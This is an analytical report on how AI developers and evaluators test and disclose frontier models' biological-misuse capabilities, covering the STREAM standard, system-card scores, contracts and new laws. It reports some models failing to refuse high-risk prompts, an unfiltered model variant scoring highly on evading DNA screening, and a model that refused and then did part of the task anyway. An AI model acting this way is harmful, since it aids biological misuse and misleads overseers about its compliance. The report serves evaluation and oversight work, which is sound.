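| Government classification | Intelligence about threats, and some government test results | When the government declassifies it |
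| Commercial confidentiality | Prompting methods, customised software and details of the model | When it no longer gives a competitor an advantage |
| Legal exposure | Technical data under export controls or similar laws | When a regulator or the law permits release |

When a developer withholds a test without saying why, it is hard to judge whether the decision is justified, because the reason determines who should be denied access. SecureBio keeps the questions in its Virology Capabilities Test private mainly to stop models from learning the answers. That justifies keeping the questions off the internet, but not withholding them from an outside reviewer who agrees to protect them. Information hazard, the risk that the material itself could help someone cause harm, can justify withholding it from most reviewers too.

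Legal restrictions can prevent a test from taking place. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented but realistic example. A developer wants to compare its model with human experts on questions that fall under US export controls. It would have to recruit only people who qualify as "US persons" and wait six to twelve months for approval in each technical area. The developer drops the comparison and explains why in its report.

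For several of these reasons, evaluators also limit what they tell one another. In the international working group convened by NTI and Concordia AI, participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public. They must not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, unpublished test questions or proprietary results, even with company names removed. The group doesn't publish its list of members. These rules make it possible for evaluators from China and the United States to meet, but they also prevent members from checking each other's unpublished work there.

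### Whether hazard explains the missing details

Ho and Berg argued in June 2025 that information hazard was unlikely to fully explain why developers left out details, because some of the missing details would be no use to an attacker. For example, Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores in its trial of how much Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Its threshold for significant additional risk was five times an internet-only baseline of 25%, or 125%, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%.

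Ho and Berg also found that developers often failed to explain how they had elicited a model's abilities or who had carried out adversarial testing. Four of the eight developers they examined (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about whether they had tested for biological risk. xAI has since reported some results. More broadly, Ho and Berg were concerned that developers have an incentive to test or report too little, since evidence of danger brings extra safeguards and inconvenience.

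The best reply is that details that are harmless separately can help an attacker when combined. A marking scheme shows which steps the experts consider decisive, a full account of elicitation shows how to get more out of the model, and an attacker who knows an expert's name knows whose knowledge is worth seeking. Working out what is safe to publish also takes time. Microsoft's team spent well over a year on one paper, while a developer has to finish a system card covering several biological tests by the day of the release. Leaving out anything doubtful is reasonable under those conditions. Ho and Berg accept part of this, acknowledging "genuinely difficult tradeoffs" and that Anthropic may have had a valid reason to withhold its marking scheme.

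The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold marking schemes and prompts, but not the maximum score on a scale. It also doesn't explain why companies leave out different details. When Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, it included confidence intervals but not the human experts' scores. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores for comparison with their own models but left out confidence intervals. Neither detail is hazardous, and a shared fear of helping attackers would presumably have led all three companies to omit the same one. Haste and the lack of a common standard seem more likely explanations.

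### The STREAM standard, item by item

STREAM (a Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) is an attempt at that common standard. McCaslin and colleagues, who include staff of SecureBio and METR, wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological question sets and similar tests. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and no points otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for an expert score that appears only in the original paper about the test.

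Under the standard, a developer can leave out sensitive material without losing points if it shows the material to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the report. McCaslin and colleagues note where this is likely to be necessary, but they don't sort all the criteria by sensitivity. The table sorts them for a typical test with some hazardous content, though the sorting is a matter of judgement.

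| What the report should give | Treatment | Qualification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The ability tested and the threat it relates to | Summarise | Give the type of attacker and of help, not the route |
| Scores that would indicate or rule out the ability | Publish | |
| An example question and answer | Vetted reviewers | Publish a redacted version |
| Number of questions | Publish | |
| Answer format and scoring method | Publish | |
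| How the answer key was made and checked | Publish | Keep the key itself private |
| Human markers: qualifications and recruitment | Publish | Omit names |
| Human markers: instructions and procedure | Summarise | A full marking scheme may describe a working answer |
| Human markers: level of agreement | Publish | |
| AI marker: model used and any changes to it | Publish | |
| AI marker: instructions and procedure | Summarise | Redact the example prompt |
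| AI marker: whether anyone checked its marks | Publish | |
| Versions of the model tested | Publish | |
| Active safeguards and attempts to get around them | Vetted reviewers | Publish the types of safeguard and the effort spent |
| Elicitation methods | Vetted reviewers | Publish the tools, time limits and general approach |
| Main scores | Publish | |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | Publish | |
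| Results under other test conditions | Summarise | Details may show which tool helps most |
| Human comparison: number of people, qualifications and recruitment | Publish | |
| Human comparison: scores | Publish | |
| Human comparison: time, resources and incentives | Publish | |
| No human comparison: the reason | Publish | |
| No human comparison: an alternative yardstick | Publish | |
| Conclusion about risk and the evidence for it | Summarise | Give the conclusion in full and sensitive evidence in outline |
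| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Publish | |
| Forecast of performance in the near future | Publish | |
| Time between the results and the release | Publish | |
| Disagreements about what the results mean | Summarise | Omit hazardous specifics |

On this sorting, developers can safely publish 19 of the 28 items in full and another six in summary. The other three belong mainly with vetted reviewers, though each can have a public version. This supports Ho and Berg's argument, since most of what a reader needs to judge a test is about numbers, people and procedure.

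Elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, is the hardest part of a test to report. Readers need to know how hard the testers tried, because a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to draw it out. But the exact prompts that worked best would also be useful to an attacker, and a rival company might want them too. The sensible compromise is for the developer to publish the tools, the computing limits and the hours spent, and for an outside reviewer to examine the prompts and state whether the work was thorough.

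Results under other test conditions may help an attacker even when they look harmless. Suppose a model scores 40% alone, 45% with web search and 75% with a particular piece of biological software. A table of those scores would help readers understand the model, but an attacker could also learn from it which software to get. The developer could instead report that the best combination of tools added 35 points, and name the tools only to reviewers.

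The most neglected item may be the results that would have changed the conclusion. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, a developer lists five possible findings, any three of which would raise the model's risk level, and gives the list to the British and American institutes before testing begins. One of the five is that AI raises novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. Publishing such a list does not harm security, and it makes it hard for a company to reinterpret an awkward result afterwards. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.2 lacked such a list.

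A developer that follows STREAM perfectly may still have run a bad test, because the standard covers only whether a reader has enough information to find the faults. Its first version also doesn't fully cover uplift trials or adversarial exercises such as the one on threat ideation. For uplift trials, McCaslin and colleagues suggest borrowing from medicine, where researchers register their plans in advance and follow set rules for reporting results. Active Site's trial of novices, with its registered main outcome, is close to this model.

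### How published system cards have scored

The standard's creators consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion. No system card seems to have come close. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of them applied STREAM to reports from spring 2025, choosing ones that were unusually detailed for the time:

| Model | Criteria at least partly met, for individual tests |
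| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 on ProtocolQA, and 8 of 22 on a set of long-form questions |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 |

The totals vary because some criteria don't apply to every test. If each criterion is judged by the best reporting from any of the three companies, 16 of 23 were at least partly met, including eight that were fully met. Developers could therefore improve their reporting a great deal just by copying one another.

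None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. Among other things, they left out example questions, full details of elicitation, and what results would have changed the conclusion. Secrecy could explain the first two omissions, but it is a poor reason for the third. Anthropic, for example, described one private test only as 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps involved in making them. Readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan, which even a heavily redacted example would have shown.

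Missing details can change what a score appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which made the new model look no better. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio later ran its recommended version, which is marked more strictly, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, but not that it was easier and might hide an improvement. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others, though the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

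The companies wrote all three scored reports before STREAM existed, and the people who scored them had helped write the standard. To limit their own bias, they usually had two people score each test separately, and they sent the results to the companies for comment before finalising them. No comparable scoring of the 2026 system cards seems to be available. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra appears to do better on some items, since it gives thresholds for individual tests and explains where they came from, but OpenAI gave neither for its GPT-6.2 ideation exercise.

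A more recent comparison suggests that the gap between companies is still wide. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded nine developers on how much safety information they share in general, not only about biology. Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−, and the other six got a D+ or lower.

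## What evidence shows that testing is under way

Outsiders almost never get to watch a biological test, so they have to judge from indirect evidence. A company could easily issue a press statement without testing anything, but it would have much less reason to correct a published score unless somebody had run the test. The signs outsiders can check, roughly from weakest to strongest, are a general statement, a budget, a named partner, a contract notice, the registration or ethics approval of a trial, a dated result with its method, a report by the evaluator itself, a public correction, and a release decision that changed because of a result.

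### Statements, budgets and partners

A general statement that testing is under way doesn't prove that it is, because an organisation that had done nothing could write the same sentence. Ho and Berg quote an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, in which the company wrote in May 2025 that it had "funded longer-term studies" of how tacit knowledge and laboratory skills affect biological risk. The claim was probably true, since Active Site's trial of novices took place that summer with money from the Frontier Model Forum, to which Anthropic belongs. But a reader in May couldn't have checked it, because Anthropic didn't name the researchers, the sum or a completion date in that passage.

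A budget is better evidence because it commits money, but the money may not be for testing. In October 2026, the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public funding. OpenAI promised another £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines, treatments and other countermeasures, according to the government's text, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer reprinted. Its wider mission includes understanding and preventing threats, so it may eventually test models, but the government hasn't committed it to doing so.

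The same package contained better evidence of testing, though this evidence got less attention. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reported an extra £120 million for the UK AI Security Institute, which regularly evaluates leading models. (The article's euro figures are read here as pounds because its dollar figure for the lab matches the one in Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*, which uses pounds.) The funding doesn't show how much biology testing the institute will do, because the institute also works on cybersecurity and other risks.

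In February 2026, the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead work on biological and other weapons-related risks for the EU AI Office, and named SecureBio as a partner. Naming a partner makes a false claim riskier, because the partner could deny it. SecureBio (2026) published its own announcement a day later. The two accounts agree on the subject and the three-year term, which makes both more believable. They disagree slightly about who the partners are. SecureBio lists three organisations as consortium members, but FAR.AI describes them as subcontractors.

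A partnership may also have little to do with testing. Google DeepMind's scientists will work with the UK's new lab on research, and the company will "look to provide" access to its models, but neither promise commits it to having them tested. OpenAI names the UK AI Security Institute as a partner in biology, but the institute's results in the GPT-6 Astra system card are about monitoring the model's reasoning.

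### Contracts and registrations

SecureBio has reported a biology contract with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and an official record supports this. *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) is an official notice of contract awards from NIST, the agency that houses CAISI. It lists five organisations that NIST chose on 14 August 2025: Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. The agreements ran for a year, with four optional one-year extensions.

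In the notice, NIST gives a ceiling of $3 million, but these are "basic ordering agreements", which set the terms for future orders without obliging the government to place any, as Signature Science (2025) explained when it announced its own selection. It is unclear whether the ceiling applies to each organisation or to all five together, so the combined maximum could be $3 million or $15 million. For SecureBio, the contract database entry Federal Compass' *Commerce Award* shows a single order, from October 2025, worth $331,800. That is about 11% of $3 million, though SecureBio may have received more orders since.

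The notice is good evidence that the US government wanted new biological tests and had found people to write them, but it doesn't show that anyone has used those tests on a particular model.

The EU contract is similarly documented. In its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the European Commission sought contractors to model risks, build tests that will remain private to the Commission, design a reporting template, and run adversarial tests and uplift studies on request. The €9.08 million budget reported in The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* covers six lots, an average of about €1.5 million each. SecureBio shares one lot with its partners for three years, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio plans to adapt existing tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, write new ones where coverage is poor, and compare models with human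 experts. The tender notice confirms that the Commission wanted this work, but the evidence that SecureBio and its partners won it is their own claim.

Registration and ethics approval are more specific evidence than a contract because they concern a planned experiment. Ethics approval means a review board has read a plan involving human volunteers. Registration commits the researchers to a main outcome, and Active Site reported its main outcome even though the group with AI did slightly worse.

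Both still prove only that a test was planned. The follow-up trial that Active Site scheduled for 2026, for example, might be late, cancelled, or finished and awaiting publication. A missing registration is little evidence that other kinds of testing aren't happening, because a developer that gives a model written questions has no volunteers to protect and normally nothing to register.

### Results, reports and corrections

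A dated result with its method is usually the first direct sign that a test has taken place, and the method lets other people question the result. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company counted refusals in enough detail for readers to see that its adjusted scores are upper limits. A company could invent a plausible set of scores, settings and exceptions, but this would take a lot of work and be risky if its customers can run similar tests.

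Readers may mistake a test result for a permanent fact about the model. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5, which scored 53.2% on the World-Class Biology test. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio said that model's score of 68% was about nine points higher than GPT-5.5's, which implies that GPT-5.5 scored about 59%. Both figures for GPT-5.5 may be right, since the versions and settings could differ. But GPT-5.4 had scored 57.2%, so GPT-5.5 appears worse than GPT-5.4 by the first figure and slightly better by the second.

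A developer also chooses which results go into its system card, which is less of a problem when the evaluator publishes its own report. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, includes a result that OpenAI is unlikely to have advertised. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and answered 99% of safe ones, while the best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. If the high-risk prompts are the 249 that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse regardless of who asks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse about 85 of them. The standard error from the choice of prompts would be about three percentage points (√(0.66 × 0.34 / 249)), so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

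The report also contains results that would have been hard to get without OpenAI's cooperation. SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that the public couldn't use, with neither content filters nor trained refusals. That version set a new high score on the test of evading DNA screening, while the version intended for release refused the task. This suggests that OpenAI gave SecureBio special access and let it look for dangerous abilities as well as check the finished product.

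An evaluator's report isn't necessarily independent. METR (2026), which tested the same model on software tasks, said that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers can't know what it could have published under a different arrangement.

SecureBio goes further in its published principles. As well as not letting developers remove unfavourable findings, it refuses funding that depends on the results and promises to disclose who paid for each assessment. If it redacts anything, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Readers have to trust SecureBio to follow these rules, but because they are published, a dissatisfied employee or a rival could cite them if SecureBio broke one.

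A public correction is unusually good evidence that a test took place. On 30 October 2026, Infobae reported, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on World-Class Biology from 61.6% to 59.2% because only Astra's run had used web search. The correction required a real run with recorded settings, and somebody had to compare those settings with those used for other models. If OpenAI had made up the number, it would have had no reason to draw attention to it eight weeks later.

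In the change log at the top of the Astra card, OpenAI had already reported on 22 September that a misconfiguration had affected some of the model's health scores.

Corrections can mislead because readers see only the ones that a company announces. A developer with no corrections may be very careful, may never recheck its results, or may edit them quietly. The direction of a correction also matters. The October correction made Astra look slightly less knowledgeable and therefore slightly less dangerous, so OpenAI had little reason, on safety grounds, to hide it. An upward correction to a worrying score would be stronger evidence of honesty.

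### Decisions that changed

The best evidence of testing is a decision that a company would probably have made differently without it. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 after concluding that it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, and according to Ho and Berg, the model's biological abilities were the main reason. An earlier model, Claude 3 Opus, hadn't reached even Anthropic's most cautious biological thresholds. The change is evidence that Anthropic had test results and that senior people read them and were willing to inconvenience customers because of them.

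Companies also restrict models for reasons unrelated to biology tests. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of problems with controlling AI agents. A restriction can also be good publicity, since a model too powerful for general release sounds impressive. A specific test result that led to a specific change is therefore better evidence of testing than a restriction alone.

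The fix to GPT-6.2 Astra meets that standard better than most delayed releases do. OpenAI changed a safeguard after SecureBio reported that the model rarely refused requests about evading DNA screening. The release date did not change, but SecureBio published the results from before and after the fix.

### How much a sign should change an outsider's mind

How strongly a sign suggests that a developer is testing depends on how often the sign appears among developers that test and how often it appears among those that don't. In an invented example, 100 of 200 AI developers test for biological misuse, so an outsider who knows nothing else about a developer would put the odds that it tests at even.

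| What the outsider finds | Developers that test | Developers that don't | Chance that a developer tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A press statement | 90 | 60 | 90 ÷ 150 = 60% |
| No press statement | 10 | 40 | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% |
| An evaluator's report | 40 | 1 | 40 ÷ 41 = 98% |
| No evaluator's report | 60 | 99 | 60 ÷ 159 = 38% |

The press statement raises the probability only from 50% to 60%, because most of the developers that don't test issue one too. The evaluator's report raises it to 98%, even though fewer than half of the developers that test have one. The report is so convincing because developers that don't test almost never have one. If ten of them had misleading reports, the probability would be 40 ÷ 50, or 80%.

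The absence of a report lowers the probability only to 38%, because most developers that test don't have one either. In a more open field, where 95 of the 100 developers that test had a public report, its absence would lower the probability to about 5% (5 ÷ 104). Biological testing is less open because the EU AI Office is commissioning tests that will stay private, and evaluators have good reasons to keep some results from the public. With the numbers used here, the absence of a press statement is stronger evidence that a developer isn't testing than the absence of a report, since nearly every developer that tests would issue a statement.

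Repeated news coverage can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. Hindustan Times, Engadget, Business Standard and The St Kitts Nevis Observer all covered the UK's new lab, but they all repeated the same government announcement. Four independent pieces of evidence, each as informative as the press statement in the example, would each multiply the odds by 1.5 and together raise the probability to about 84%, whereas four reports of the same statement leave it at 60%.

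### Developers that publish no biological tests

In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published information about biological testing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. They counted a developer as reporting a test if it published even a line or two about its methods and results. Of the four developers that did report tests, Anthropic described ten for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini, while Google DeepMind and Meta reported less. OpenAI's biology section for o3 and o4-mini was substantially shorter than those for its earlier models o1 and o3-mini.

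xAI no longer belongs on the list, since it has published biology results for Grok 4.6. Nobody seems to have published a newer count that covers the other three, so the finding about them is well over a year old. It also doesn't cover developers outside the original eight.

Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek all release models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. This makes the lack of published tests more serious, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw the model if somebody later finds a dangerous ability. Developers can still test open-weight models. Meta reported some biological tests for Llama 4, which also has open weights.

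Outsiders can also test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, though tests run after the weights are public come too late to affect the decision to release them. SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading open-weight models, and Ho and Berg note that RAND's analyses had covered more than 30 language models. Some of the outside evaluations Ho and Berg found didn't name the models, so a model might have had a biological test without the public knowing.

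### What the law requires

Four laws now require some large developers to assess or report catastrophic risks, or soon will. None of them prescribes a particular biological test.

| Law | When it applies | What developers must do | Outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Since 2 August 2025 for new general-purpose models | Evaluate the most capable models, including with adversarial tests, and reduce serious risks | The AI Office can evaluate models itself |
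| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments when releasing a model | No required audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | No required audit |
| Illinois' SB 315 | From 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Similar, with summaries that software can read | Yearly audit by an independent third party |

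The EU duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the risks that developers must always assess. It also calls for independent outside evaluators unless, for example, a developer can't find qualified ones.

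Developers that follow the code send their full reports to the AI Office and publish a summary only where needed to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral signed the code in 2025, so it may be giving regulators biological test results that it does not publish. The Act also allows the Commission to require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict a model's availability.

The American laws make more of this public. All three apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure, and place the heaviest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their definitions of catastrophic risk as almost identical. California's definition covers a model that gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological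 weapon, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Being based in France or China doesn't exempt a developer from these laws. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that they reach any developer of such models whose products people in the three states can use. But some makers of open-weight models may be exempt from the main duties because they fall below the computing or revenue threshold.

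New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk (2026). The act copies its framework requirements from California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how much outside evaluators were involved. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, says a system card containing this information is enough to comply. Developers may redact material to protect public safety or trade secrets, among other reasons, but must justify the redactions and keep records.

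These duties should make published claims more reliable. California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer takes a bigger legal risk by inventing a test in a required report than by making a vague claim in an interview. The duties also make a missing risk summary more informative, because if the law clearly covers a developer that hasn't published one, the developer has either broken the law or not released a new model.

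Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. New York's original bill also required them, but legislators removed the provision, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois' audits begin in 2028, and the bill set criteria for auditors' independence, including their financial ties (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The law's penalties are modest, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Those amounts are at most 0.2% and 0.6% of the revenue of a company large enough to need an audit.

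The state laws may not last in their present form. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York and Illinois completed their laws after that order.

### Whether the tests are good

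Evidence that a test took place does not always show that it was done well. OpenAI's correction of the Astra score makes it almost certain that somebody ran the test, but it also shows that the first published comparison was unfair. The correction counts in favour of OpenAI's checking, since somebody caught the error.

Outsiders can judge a test's quality only if they know how the evaluators made it and how hard they tried to find its weaknesses. The 66% refusal rate for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from prompts that fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote by hand. SecureBio kept only the prompts that reviewers agreed on over three rounds. Both steps make it less likely that the model did badly because the prompts were poor.

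The testing in SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report also appears careful. Three scientists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience questioned the model by hand for about 22 hours, though that is a short time to explore a model's knowledge of biology. SecureBio also noticed that the model sometimes output a refusal and then did part of the task anyway, which a simple count of refusals would have missed. SecureBio stated that it hadn't systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, and this openness makes its other findings more credible.

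Precise-looking numbers are a less reliable sign of good testing. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test. That margin seems to cover only the variation between repeated runs, not the larger effect of which questions are in the test.

Illinois' audits won't show whether the tests are good either, because auditors check whether the developer complied with the law. A developer could run every test it promised in its framework and pass the audit, even if its models had reached near-maximum scores on those tests years earlier.
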